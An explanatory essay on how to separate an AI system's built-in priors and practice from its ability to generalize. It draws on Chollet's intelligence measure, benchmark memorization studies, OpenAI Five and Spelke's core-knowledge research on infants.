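# Separating Built-in Priors from Learned Skill When Measuring Generalization in AI Systems

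## Why equal scores can hide different learners

Researchers measure AI systems mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. A high score can come from knowledge the system had before it met the task, from heavy practice, or from generalization, the ability to go beyond both. Predicting how a system will behave in a new situation requires knowing how well it generalizes, which the score alone does not show. Psychologists face a similar problem when they ask how much of a child's competence was present before much learning, and some AI researchers have borrowed from their work.

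One program might multiply two-digit numbers by looking up each answer in a table of all 8,100 products, while another uses long multiplication. Both get every two-digit question right, so adding more two-digit questions will never distinguish them. A question such as 123 × 45 would, because the first program's table has no entry for it.

Language models raise the same doubt in practice, because they learn from web text and many tests are on the web. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. The model reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. These results do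 not prove that Qwen could not do the mathematics, but they do mean that MATH-500 was a poor test of whether it could.

A model's original score doesn't show whether it recalled the answers or worked them out. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a way to tell by editing the question. If a small edit changes the meaning and the model still gives the old answer, it was probably recalling. Failure on a paraphrase that keeps the meaning also suggests recall. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a statistical check that counts a problem as memorized if the model assigns it a lower probability after reading other problems from the same set. For the model Qwen3-4B, the check flagged 28.2% of GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems, and none of a variant named GSM8K+.

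### Skill, ability and experience

Much of the vocabulary here comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet defines skill as how well a system performs a given task at a given time, averaged over all the test runs the task could produce. An ability is what lets a system become skilled at many tasks, including ones nobody prepared it for. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) cites the psychologist Woodrow's old phrase for the same idea, "the capacity to acquire capacity".

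Experience is the relevant information a learner receives about a task while learning it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) illustrates why this matters with an example from school mathematics. Two models can get the same mark on the same question, but one that has seen three questions of that type may have to reason its way to the answer, while one that has seen 10,000 may use something closer to muscle memory.

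Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, distinguish three uses of the word "generalization": the process of forming a rule from examples, the resulting rule, and the application of that rule to new cases. When we test a system, we observe only the third.

In people, skill is decent evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using some general ability to learn, which should help with other tasks too. Chollet argues that this inference depends on how humans acquire skills. It fails for a chess program whose engineers wrote the search procedure themselves, because the general ability that produced the program's skill was theirs.

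### What "prior" can mean

A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before receiving any of the task's data. This definition is deliberately broad because different fields use the word differently.

Engineers often use "prior" to mean a bias in the architecture or learning algorithm, usually called an inductive bias, that leads a learner to prefer some of the rules that fit its data over others. Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, distinguishes the two terms. A prior is structure that the problem has, an inductive bias is what the learner assumes about that structure, and good design makes them match.

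Developmental psychologists use "prior" to mean knowledge that evolution supplied, such as an infant's expectation that objects persist when hidden. Such knowledge is central to what Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge. Chollet divides human priors into reflexes, strategies for learning, and knowledge about the world. He wants tests to control only for the knowledge, because a test of intelligence should measure the learning strategies. He admits that the line between the two is blurred, since the brain's machinery for navigation could count as either.

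For a Bayesian statistician, a prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses, fixed before the data arrive and then updated. People who work with language models often use the word for the knowledge a model gained in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. The model acquired that knowledge through experience, so it is a prior only relative to a later task. A claim about a model's priors therefore has to specify the task and the point after which learning no longer counts as part of the prior.

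Some cases don't fit these distinctions neatly. A convolutional network, a design for recognizing images, applies the same small set of weights to every patch of a picture, so an edge detector that works in one corner works everywhere else. This weight sharing is an inductive bias because the developers built it in, but it also looks like knowledge about the world, roughly that moving an object doesn't change what it is. However, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertisement clicks into "images" and found that convolutional networks also generalized on these, although the tables have no spatial layout. So the bias is partly specific to pictures and partly a more general preference for simple rules.

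The developer could instead leave the architecture alone and use data augmentation, training on shifted copies of every picture with their original labels. The copies formally count as experience, but they add no new observation of the world, only the developer's belief that a shifted cat is still a cat. An evaluator who penalizes built-in structure and ignores the training set would mark down the convolutional network but not the augmented one, even though much the same knowledge went into both.

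Worked hints in a prompt are even harder to classify. The model's weights stay fixed, so whatever it retains from pretraining is the prior, and the hints count as experience because they arrive with the task. But the hints are also the product of somebody else's learning. *From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (2026) reports that long written guidance of this sort raised the weaker of two models from 41.8% to 49.0% and lowered the stronger from 60.1% to 50.7%. Anyone who saw only the scores with guidance would think the models were nearly equal, though they were about 18 points apart without it. The result also suggests that the amount of text supplied is a poor measure of experience.

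### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert made famous in the 1990s, rule out comparing learners with no priors at all. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a version of these theorems by counting.

Suppose a task has n possible inputs and k possible answers to each, and the learner has seen the right answers for m of the inputs. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ different rules fit everything it has seen. For any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these rules give each possible answer. If all rules were equally likely to begin with, each answer therefore still has a 1 in k chance of being right, and no way of processing the data improves on guessing. With two possible answers, every learner averages 50% on unseen inputs.

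In one example, the possible inputs and answers are the numbers 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict the answer for 0. Most people answer 0, from the rule f(x) = x. But the rule f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also fits the three points and gives 9. About 288 quintillion rules fit, and about 15 quintillion of them give each possible answer for 0, so whatever makes 0 the better guess must come from outside the data.

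The obvious objection to the no free lunch theorem is that real-world rules are not drawn at random. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates this with the colour of the sky. Under the theorem's assumption, a green sky would be just as likely as a blue one tomorrow, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Goldblum and colleagues add evidence that real data sets compress well, which random ones almost never do, and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns even before training. They reject the popular conclusion that every problem needs its own tailor-made learner, and their experiments are good evidence for their view.

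That answers the pessimistic reading of the theorem, but it does not produce a learner without priors, because a lean towards simple patterns is itself a prior. Past success cannot supply the first prior either. Evolution, for example, can sharpen a bias only if the starting population already had one. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each wired from birth to compute one rule, in which any creature that gives a wrong answer dies. After three days, all the survivors have the first three answers right. But if the original population contained every rule equally often, the survivors do no better than chance on day four.

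Every learner that generalizes has priors, and removing all of them would also remove its ability to learn. Chollet therefore treats human priors as the source of human learning ability rather than a limit on it. An evaluator can account for priors either by using a formula that lowers a learner's score for the priors it has, or by choosing tasks that assume the same priors for everybody, as the ARC tests try to do.

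### A lookup table that masters any game

Practice can distort a score as badly as priors can. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores situations, each paired with the right action. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and returns its action. This system learns and generalizes a little, since it handles situations close to the stored ones.

With more data, the gaps between the program's stored cases shrink. If the data samples a video game densely enough, nearly every position is close to one already in the table, and the program can play extremely well. But how far it can generalize from each stored case depends only on its similarity measure, which was fixed at the start, so the millionth case adds as much coverage as the tenth did, or less if it overlaps with earlier cases. If the game changes, the program has to start over. Chollet writes that unlimited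 data lets developers "buy" skill, just as unlimited hand-coded knowledge does.

In 2019 he thought the deep learning systems of the day were much like such a table, and his main example was OpenAI Five, a team of five neural-network players for Dota 2. In this video game, two teams of five fight over a map. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI (2019) reported that it had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself over ten months. A year earlier, Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told PCGamesInsider.biz that a human may need up to 20,000 hours to turn professional. By those figures, the system had practiced for nearly 20,000 times as long.

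OpenAI Five also had help from its developers, which *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes. The system played 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written scripts decided the order in which it bought items. Team members used their own knowledge of the game to choose extra reward signals. The developers also varied characters and items at random during training to prepare the system for unfamiliar opponents.

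OpenAI's Dota 2 system won 99.4% of its 7,257 public games, and still about 99% if one leaves out the many that its opponents abandoned. Ten of its 42 losses came against a single team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). ONE Esports reported that this team avoided fights, spread its attacks across the map and made heavy use of invisibility, which the system handled badly. The team exploited this weakness reliably, but nearly everyone else lost, so the record only partly supports Chollet's claim that ordinary players found ways to beat the system reliably within days of its public release.

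The comparison with a table is also imperfect. The system took in about 16,000 values at every step, and even 45,000 years of play could not sample that space densely enough for literal lookup, so the network must have generalized between situations much further apart than a table could. It also played passably alongside human teammates after training only with copies of itself, which surprised its makers. But when OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25 characters, the system's play with the new ones reached roughly the 95th percentile of players after several weeks and was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the final.

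Berner and colleagues also trained a second system from scratch on the final version of their code. It used about a fifth of the computing and won over 98% of its games against the first. The reduction in computing came largely from what the developers had learned in the meantime. Someone who compared only the computing used to train each system would credit the second learner with efficiency that came partly from its developers.

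### New to the system, or new to its developers

Chollet arranges generalization in levels, according to how unfamiliar a situation can be before the system fails.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cases that hold no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that searches every position |
| Local | New cases of a known kind, after dense sampling of that kind | A classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs |
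| Broad | A wide family of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans |

In 2019 he doubted that any machine had reached the broad level. That judgment is now dated. Seven years later, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that general-purpose models can handle new problems and ask what bias could explain this. The scale is still useful if one also specifies for whom a situation is new.

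A system shows system-centric generalization when it succeeds in situations it has not met, and developer-aware generalization when its developers had not met or prepared for those situations either. Ordinary test sets measure system-centric generalization. If a programmer studies a hundred sample puzzles and writes rules that solve the next hundred, the new puzzles are unfamiliar to the program, but the programmer anticipated their pattern. Games that generate new levels for each test have the same weakness when the developers have access to the level generator, because they can produce as much practice material as they like.

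In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026), an AI agent designed priors for robots that learn skills from a few demonstrations. With larger numbers of demonstrations, robots with and without these priors did about equally well on situations like those in training. But the robots with the priors did better out of distribution, on cases from a different source than the training data. The equal scores had therefore hidden a difference between the learners, and the gain is real in the system-centric sense. However, the agent proposed several priors and kept the one that did best on a development set of out-of-distribution cases, a step that added between 10 and 24 points. The agent had therefore used shifts of this kind to choose the prior, even though the robots had not encountered them in training.

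Chollet also applies the distinction to people, with evolution in the role of the developer. Humans learn to play the piano and solve linear algebra problems, though the environments that shaped their ancestors required neither skill.

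## What humans may know before they learn

An evaluator who wants to adjust a learner's score for its priors, or to give people and machines the same priors, needs to know what people start with. Chollet took his answer from the theory of core knowledge, which the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has developed with colleagues over four decades. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) summarizes the 2022 book that sets out the fullest version of the theory. She argues that infants have at least six systems, each representing one kind of thing: objects, places, number, forms, agents and social beings.

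Spelke places these systems between perception and belief. They work automatically and outside awareness, as perception does, but like beliefs they concern things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an untouched object or the goal behind a movement. She thinks they are ancient, shared by many animals, and constant throughout life, underneath whatever a person learns later.

Spelke (2024) calls a system innate if it already works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things it represents. This definition, from *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, corrects the one in her book. Innate knowledge in this sense is a knowledge prior relative to everything the infant later learns about those things.

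### What the six systems represent

*Core Knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) describes the core system for representing objects by three principles. Objects move as connected wholes (cohesion), follow unbroken and unobstructed paths (continuity), and affect each other only by touching (contact). Infants seem to track objects by where they go and to ignore what kind of objects they are. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed 10-month-olds a toy duck and a shoe that came out in turn from opposite sides of one screen. When the screen was removed, the infants were no more surprised by one object than by two, although they had noticed that the duck and the shoe looked different. In another study, with two screens and a visible gap between them, infants did expect two objects.

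The system for places represents the distances and directions of the surfaces around a navigator. Linda Hermer and Spelke let 18-month-olds see where a toy was hidden in a rectangular room, turned them around with their eyes closed until they were disoriented, and let them search. The toddlers used the room's shape and ignored a brightly colored wall that would have helped them. Disoriented rats do the same.

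**Number.** This system represents the approximate number of items in a set, whether seen or heard. Its accuracy in comparing two sets depends on the ratio of their sizes, so six-month-olds can tell 8 from 16 but not 8 from 9. Spelke attributes the ability to recognize exactly two or three things at a glance to the object system instead, which can track about three at once.

**Agents.** Infants expect agents to pursue goals efficiently. In one experiment, three-month-olds watched a hand reach over a barrier and make an object light up by touching it. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the hand still took the detour. But infants of this age don't know which goals people usually have, and newborns attend equally to the movements of a human and a hen.

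The **social beings** system represents individuals who share experiences and form lasting bonds. Four-month-olds look longer at a character who has imitated another than at one who responded differently. Spelke admits that very young infants' social behavior is hard to interpret. For example, the only newborn imitation that researchers have reproduced involves mouth movements.

**Forms.** This system captures the typical shapes and uses of kinds of things, perhaps especially plants. It is the least studied of the six.

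Spelke also thinks that the systems compete for attention, so young infants have trouble combining them. These infants seem to treat a person's movement either as an action on an object or as a social gesture. At about 10 months, they begin to understand acts that are both, such as offering someone a toy. Spelke suspects that learning language makes this possible.

### How researchers test infants

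Infants look less and less at something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. If they then look longer at a new display, they have noticed a difference. Kellman and Spelke (1983) used this method in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* to test whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as one thing.

Sixteen infants watched a rod slide back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once their looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters removed the block and showed two moving displays in turn, three times each. One was a complete rod, and the other was two short rods with a gap where the block had been. The broken rod closely resembled what the infants had seen, but an infant who had assumed the rod was connected behind the block should find the complete rod familiar and the broken one new.

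The infants' interest did not recover for the complete rod, but it rose sharply for the broken one. Another 16 infants first saw a display in which only the top part of the rod moved, and they then looked about equally at the two test displays. So a general preference for broken rods cannot explain the result.

In further experiments, when the visible parts stood still, infants gave no sign of seeing one object, even if the parts had the same color and lined up. This counts against the Gestalt psychologists, who held that perception is built to find the simplest figure. Jean Piaget held that infants construct their idea of an object by acting on things over their first two years, but four-month-olds have barely begun to act on things. Kellman and Spelke suggested that infants may instead have an inherent conception of an object. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a four-month-old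 has had plenty of time to watch things move. Newborns have passed a version of the test, but according to Spelke only when the rod jumped rapidly from position to position.

Newborns have had much less time to learn. In *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers* (Izard, Sann and colleagues, 2009), the infants were on average 49 hours old. For two minutes they heard syllables in groups of a fixed size, for example one syllable repeated four times, a pause, then another syllable repeated four times. The sounds continued while the infants saw four pictures, one after another. The number of shapes in the pictures alternated between matching the number of syllables in a group and not matching it. Observers who could not see the pictures timed how long each infant looked.

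| Numbers compared | Ratio | Infants who looked longer at the match |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 3:1 | 15 of 16 |
| 6 and 18 | 3:1 | 15 of 16 |
| 4 and 8 | 2:1 | 11 of 16 |

The infants might have matched something other than number, such as the total amount of sound and color. The experimenters therefore gave short and long sequences the same total duration by using shorter syllables in the longer ones. In the pictures, they kept the size and spacing of the shapes constant, so the total colored area grew with number. But an infant who simply liked more color would have preferred the same pictures whatever sounds it had heard.

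The result still calls for caution, partly because the experimenters excluded 50 infants, more than the 48 they kept, mostly for fussing or falling asleep. Longer looking was also taken as a sign of novelty in the rod experiment but of a match here, which leaves some room to choose an interpretation that fits the result. Izard and colleagues report that some earlier studies of older infants found a preference for the match, while others found no preference or a preference for the mismatch. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain why 15 of 16 infants leaned the same way twice.

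Some evidence comes from brain recordings rather than looking time. Izard, Dehaene-Lambertz and Dehaene (2008), in *Distinct Cerebral Pathways for Object Identity and Number in Human Infants*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of three-month-olds. A change in the number of objects produced a different pattern of activity from a change in what the objects were.

Researchers can control an animal's experience from birth. Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk raised cats in the dark, then put them on a platform between a shallow drop and an apparently deep one. A sheet of glass made both sides safe to walk on. At first the cats walked on both sides. As their vision improved over the next few days, they began to avoid the deep side, although all their experience suggested it was safe. This experiment concerns depth perception, but the same logic applies to core knowledge. *Origins of Knowledge*,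 a review of species whose young are active soon after birth, argues that researchers can hardly separate learned from unlearned number sense in humans, and recommends studying newly hatched chicks instead.

Comparing species also helps identify a system. Spelke and Kinzler look for "signature limits", characteristic failures that recur across ages and species. If toddlers and rats both ignore the colored wall, they may well be using the same inherited system.

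### Six systems and Chollet's four categories

Chollet's list for testing AI has four categories: objects and elementary physics, agents and goals, natural numbers and elementary arithmetic, and elementary geometry and topology. He wrote it in 2019, before Spelke's book, and drew on Spelke and Kinzler's paper, which proposed four systems and a possible fifth for social partners. Some of the differences below therefore reflect later changes in the theory.

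| Spelke's system | Chollet's category | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Objects and elementary physics | Nearly the same, though Chollet puts "inside" and "outside" under geometry |
| Agents | Agents and goals | Chollet adds that agents may respond to each other, which Spelke treats as social |
| Number | Natural numbers and elementary arithmetic | Spelke's system is approximate |
| Places | Geometry and topology | Merged into a broader category |
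| Forms | Geometry and topology | General geometry remains, but knowledge of natural kinds such as plants does not |
| Social beings | None | Dropped as a category |

Leaving out social beings probably matters little for a test made of abstract puzzles, but the difference over number is more serious. Chollet credits people with innate representations of small numbers that they can add, subtract and sort. On Spelke's account, children cannot tell seven dots from eight until they learn to count. A puzzle whose answer depends on there being exactly seven squares would therefore require a skill that human solvers learned from experience.

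### The dispute over the word "innate"

Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that calling knowledge innate leaves its development unexplained. They argue that every ability arises from genes interacting with conditions inside and outside the body, beginning at conception. The fact that an ability works at birth doesn't show how it developed, or that it is more fundamental than one that appears later, such as walking. If an animal raised without some experience still develops an ability, that shows only that the ability probably did not depend directly on that experience. They also note that much of Spelke's evidence comes from older infants, toddlers and children, who have had time to learn.

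Spelke replies that Moore and Lewkowicz define learning too broadly. They count any functional change that results from experience as learning, which would include a concussion. They also want researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until an experiment rules it out. She considers this impossible because experimenters can't remove some sources of stimulation, such as an animal's heartbeat.

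To some extent the two sides are answering different questions. Moore and Lewkowicz want to know how an ability develops, while Spelke's definition depends on whether the ability works before the infant has any relevant information. An evaluator mainly needs to know the second, because an ability that precedes learning counts as a prior however it developed. But the objection about age still matters to the evaluator, because showing an ability only in 10-month-olds does not show that it came before learning.

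Perhaps infants learn these things very early. Vincent Reid argues in another commentary that learning may start before birth, from light that reaches the womb. Spelke answers that rats and chicks kept in darkness perceive the world at least as well at birth as human newborns do. She expects experience to shape the fetal brain, but suspects that the most important experience is activity the brain generates itself.

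The evidence for early learning looks stronger for the social system than for objects. In a commentary published with Spelke's précis, Rongzhi Liu and Fei Xu cite a study in which infants living among people of only their own race preferred faces of that race, while Black infants living in mostly White surroundings had no such preference. In their own experiments, preschoolers and adults saw a few violations of core principles, such as a ball passing through a wall or a person who always took an inefficient route. They then became more likely to predict further violations. They readily generalized from the violations involving people but tended to explain away those involving objects, for instance by supposing the ball had gone through a gap between the wall and a screen.

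Liu and Xu conclude that people can revise core knowledge, and that the agent and social systems resemble beliefs more than perception. Spelke thinks it more plausible that the systems stay fixed and only explicit beliefs change. Her reply makes the theory difficult to refute with verbal questions, but Liu and Xu describe a possible test in which people make predictions while busy with a second task. If people then fell back on the original principles, that would support Spelke's view that the underlying system had not changed.

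### Whether six systems are too few

Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, agree with Spelke that people have innate abstract knowledge in all six areas, but they find the framework "too confining". They want to count the full set of unlearned psychological structures from which all later concepts grow. Besides core systems, these might include biases in attention, rules of thumb for particular subjects, ways of reasoning about causes, and basic distinctions such as the one between events and individual things.

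Spelke keeps the list short because of what she calls the curse of a compositional mind. A child with many innate concepts could combine them in an enormous number of ways, and would take longer to find the useful combinations. Margolis and Laurence reply that adults have far more concepts than infants and manage perfectly well. They add that a learner with only sensory concepts could also try endless wrong combinations without reaching the right idea. They ask how a learner with no sense of possibility could learn to understand what might have been or what must be.

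Spelke partly agrees about possibility. When a rat meets an unexpected barrier, it pauses, and brain cells that represent places fire in sequences that match different routes to its goal. She takes this as a sign that representations of possibility may be innate, but thinks they build on the place system. She also accepts that this kind of planning requires ways to simulate events, search through options and tell simulations from reality, and that her book did not cover them. So by her own account, the six systems are not a complete list of what people start with.

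She defends the curse by pointing to language. The words children hear most often tend to name concepts that the people around them find useful, so language narrows the search. This seems a reasonable account of how children cope with many possible concepts, but it doesn't show that the innate supply is small.

Margolis and Laurence also think Spelke's account of number lacks an innate system for exactly one, two and three. Chollet's category is closer to their view than to hers on that point. Nine other commentators propose further systems, including ones for landmarks, liquids and other nonsolid substances, and groups and dominance. Spelke considers several of these worth testing, and says some evidence fits Susan Carey's suggestion of a seventh system for language.

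### How much the genome can carry

Chollet argues that humans should have little innate knowledge, because evolution encodes information in DNA very slowly, and only information that affects survival or reproduction and stays true over long periods. Little of this knowledge should therefore be specific to humans, and most of it should be old and shared with other species.

In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador makes the related argument that the human genome is too small to store a complete list of the brain's connections. The genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, which gives 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵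 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

The genome therefore can't specify every connection in the brain. Zador still thinks that much of animal behavior is innate, and that the genome must contain compact rules for wiring the brain.

We can infer little about how many knowledge priors people have from the genome's storage capacity alone. Seven hundred and fifty megabytes would hold the text of several hundred long novels, and although the genome has many other functions, a general principle about objects might take up very little of it. We therefore can't use the calculation to determine whether people have six core systems, four or twenty. Chollet's point about evolution is more informative because it makes innate knowledge of chess or road signs very unlikely, though it still allows for a great deal of old, general knowledge.

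The genome could also supply knowledge indirectly. Spelke reports that retinal cells in fetal mice produce activity resembling what an animal sees as it moves forward, before the mice have seen anything. She suggests that similar activity might simulate moving objects and prepare infants for real ones. If so, a small set of genetic instructions could generate practice material for the brain, much as developers create extra training images for a network by shifting the ones they have.

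### What this means for test designers

Chollet wants test designers to list every prior their test assumes. He also accepts that psychologists have not settled which priors people have, and says that tests should change as the science does. Designers can state the priors they assume, but nobody can yet supply a complete, agreed list of human priors.

Mistakes in the list can favor either humans or machines. Suppose people have an innate sense of how liquids behave, but the designer leaves it off the list and includes a pouring puzzle in the test. Human solvers then have an advantage that the test does not account for. Suppose instead that the list includes exact counting, but children need years of experience to learn it. A developer may then build counting into a machine, which gives the machine an advantage because the designer assumed people are born with the same ability.

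A puzzle may also require a solver to combine several kinds of core knowledge, for example by counting objects and then moving them according to the result. If Spelke is right that young infants cannot combine their core knowledge systems, and that language later helps them do so, such a puzzle depends on more than core knowledge even when it contains no words. A designer can still specify a list of priors and compare people with machines on tasks that use them, but the human scores will also reflect what the participants have learned since infancy.

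## A formula that charges for priors and experience

In his 2019 paper, Chollet turns the ideas of skill, priors and experience into a formula. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a learner gains from its priors and experience on tasks that require it to generalize. If two learners reach the same skill, the one that started with less relevant knowledge and needed less practice scores higher. He offers this as a useful definition for research and test design, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, takes a similar view. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficiency is one sign of it.

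### Measuring information by program length

The formula needs a common unit for knowledge, practice and difficulty, and Chollet takes one from algorithmic information theory. The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. The results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion bits, because they contain no pattern that a shorter program could use.

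Relative complexity, written H(s|t), is the length of the shortest program that prints s when given another string, t, as input. Suppose t is a novel and s is the same novel with one character renamed. H(s) is large, because a program that prints the novel from scratch must contain all of it in compressed form. H(s|t) is tiny, because the program only has to replace one name. If t were a phone book instead, H(s|t) would be about as large as H(s). The difference between H(s) and H(s|t) therefore measures how much of the information in s is already in t.

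Programs are also strings, so in theory an evaluator can ask how much of a task's solution a learner contained before it started.

### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from the programs it produces. During training, the learner receives situations from the task, writes a program to respond to them, and updates itself using the feedback. This sequence of situations, responses and feedback is called the curriculum. The evaluator then freezes the last program and scores it on new situations. Chollet attributes skill to this frozen program and intelligence to the learner that wrote it.

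Let S be the shortest program that reaches a chosen level of skill in the evaluation, T the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and L₀ the learner before training. The generalization difficulty of the task is then:

Difficulty = H(S | T, L₀) ÷ H(S)

This is the fraction of the solution that T and L₀ together leave unexplained. The paper calls it the fraction "explained", but the formula gives the remainder, which the rest of the argument requires. If the simplest program that succeeds in training also succeeds in the evaluation, the difficulty is zero. A simpler version leaves out L₀ and measures system-centric generalization. Including L₀ makes the measure developer-aware, because L₀ contains whatever the developers built in.

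One of Chollet's examples uses points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labeled "true". A program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, but takes more space to write down. Chollet concludes that the shortest training program may discard information that later situations require. However, the example depends on the label he chose, since the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong if −0.1 had been labeled "false".

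The learner's priors are the fraction of the solution that it already contains:

P = (H(S) − H(S | L₀)) ÷ H(S)

The formula counts only relevant information against a learner. Having memorized a phone book barely lowers a learner's score on a puzzle about shapes. But relevant information counts even if the learner has no way of using it.

Experience is the relevant new information that training offers. If Lᵢ is the learner at step i and dᵢ is the data it receives there, then:

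E = the sum over all steps of (H(S | Lᵢ) − H(S | Lᵢ, dᵢ)) ÷ H(S)

Each term is the amount that a perfect learner, starting from the same state, could have learned from that step. Repeated information adds nothing if the learner absorbed it the first time, but otherwise it counts again. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first 10 steps of a curriculum and a slow one needs 100, only those 10 steps add to the fast learner's experience, while all 100 add to the slow one's.

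The full formula combines these quantities:

Intelligence = the average over tasks of value × skill × (the sum over curricula of probability × difficulty ÷ (P + E))

The evaluator sets the value of each task and the skill level that counts as success. The sum covers only curricula that bring the learner to that level, so a learner that succeeds only some of the time loses part of its score. A second version of the formula uses the highest skill the learner can reach instead of a fixed threshold.

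### Three learners with the same solution

The following example uses invented numbers. It has one task and one long curriculum. The value, skill and probability are all 1, and all three learners end up with the same solution.

| Learner | P | E | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 1.0 = 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 |

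Learner A starts with a tenth of the solution and gets the other nine tenths from training. A's starting state and the simplest training program together explain only half of the solution. Training can still supply the nine tenths because the data contain information that the simplest program discards.

Learner B's developers built in most of the solution, so B needs to learn little from training. The task's difficulty for B is also low, because B has little left to work out.

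Learner C starts in the same state as A and faces the same difficulty, but it learns slowly. Its experience exceeds 1 because when C fails to absorb information, the formula counts that information again each time it reappears.

A and B have the same P + E because B's extra priors are matched by an equal reduction in experience. A learner that ends up with the shortest solution must get the information in it from priors or experience, so the two must add up to at least 1, apart from lucky guesses. Since P + E is the same for both, B's lower score comes entirely from the difficulty term. Difficulty cannot be noticeably greater than 1 − P, because it excludes any part of the solution the learner already contains. For B, that limit is 0.2. With the simpler version of difficulty, which ignores the learner's starting state, A and B would tie.

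C also outscores B, although it needed 12 times as much experience. B is the better system for someone who only wants this task done, and Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure in that case. His formula is for people who want to know how well a learner would cope with something its developers had not prepared it for.

### Knowledge about the world and ways of learning

Chollet would count a learner's knowledge about the world against it, but not its way of learning, because the way of learning is what the test is meant to measure. If developers gave a learner a better way of drawing conclusions from evidence, an evaluator should therefore not subtract that improvement from its score.

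He admits that the line between learning priors and knowledge priors is blurred, and it is hard to apply even to his own examples. He lists assumptions about causality and about continuity in space and time as learning priors, and the idea of an object as a knowledge prior. But infants' expectation that objects follow unbroken paths is an assumption about both objects and continuity in space and time, so it could go on either list.

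Language is a harder case. Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines*, adopt Chollet's definition and note that chimpanzees can learn sign language, but much more slowly than people do. This suggests that chimpanzees are less intelligent, at least in this domain. However, Noam Chomsky and others have proposed that people are born with a structure for acquiring language. An evaluator should discount some of the human advantage if that structure is knowledge, but count all of it if the structure is a way of learning. Juliani and colleagues say the difficulty lies in weighing such structures against experience, and psychologists still disagree about how much structure there is.

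The formula does not separate the two kinds of prior, because L₀ includes both the learner's code for updating itself and writing programs and any facts it has stored. Suppose a learner's code always tries symmetrical patterns first. On a puzzle about symmetry, this shortens the description of the solution much as a stored fact about symmetry would, so it raises P and can lower the difficulty. Neither would make much difference on a counting puzzle.

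The formula penalizes a prior according to how relevant it is to the task, whatever kind of prior it is. A very general strategy, such as checking a guess before relying on it, has little in common with any particular solution, so it lowers the learner's score only slightly. When the tasks are varied, this achieves most of what Chollet wants. On a narrow set of similar tasks, a learning strategy that suited them would lower the score just as knowledge does.

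### Whether pretraining is a prior or experience

To keep the mathematics simple, Chollet assumes that a learner starts every task with only its built-in priors and carries over nothing it learned on earlier tasks. He says that the definitions could be extended to lifelong learning, but he doesn't work out how.

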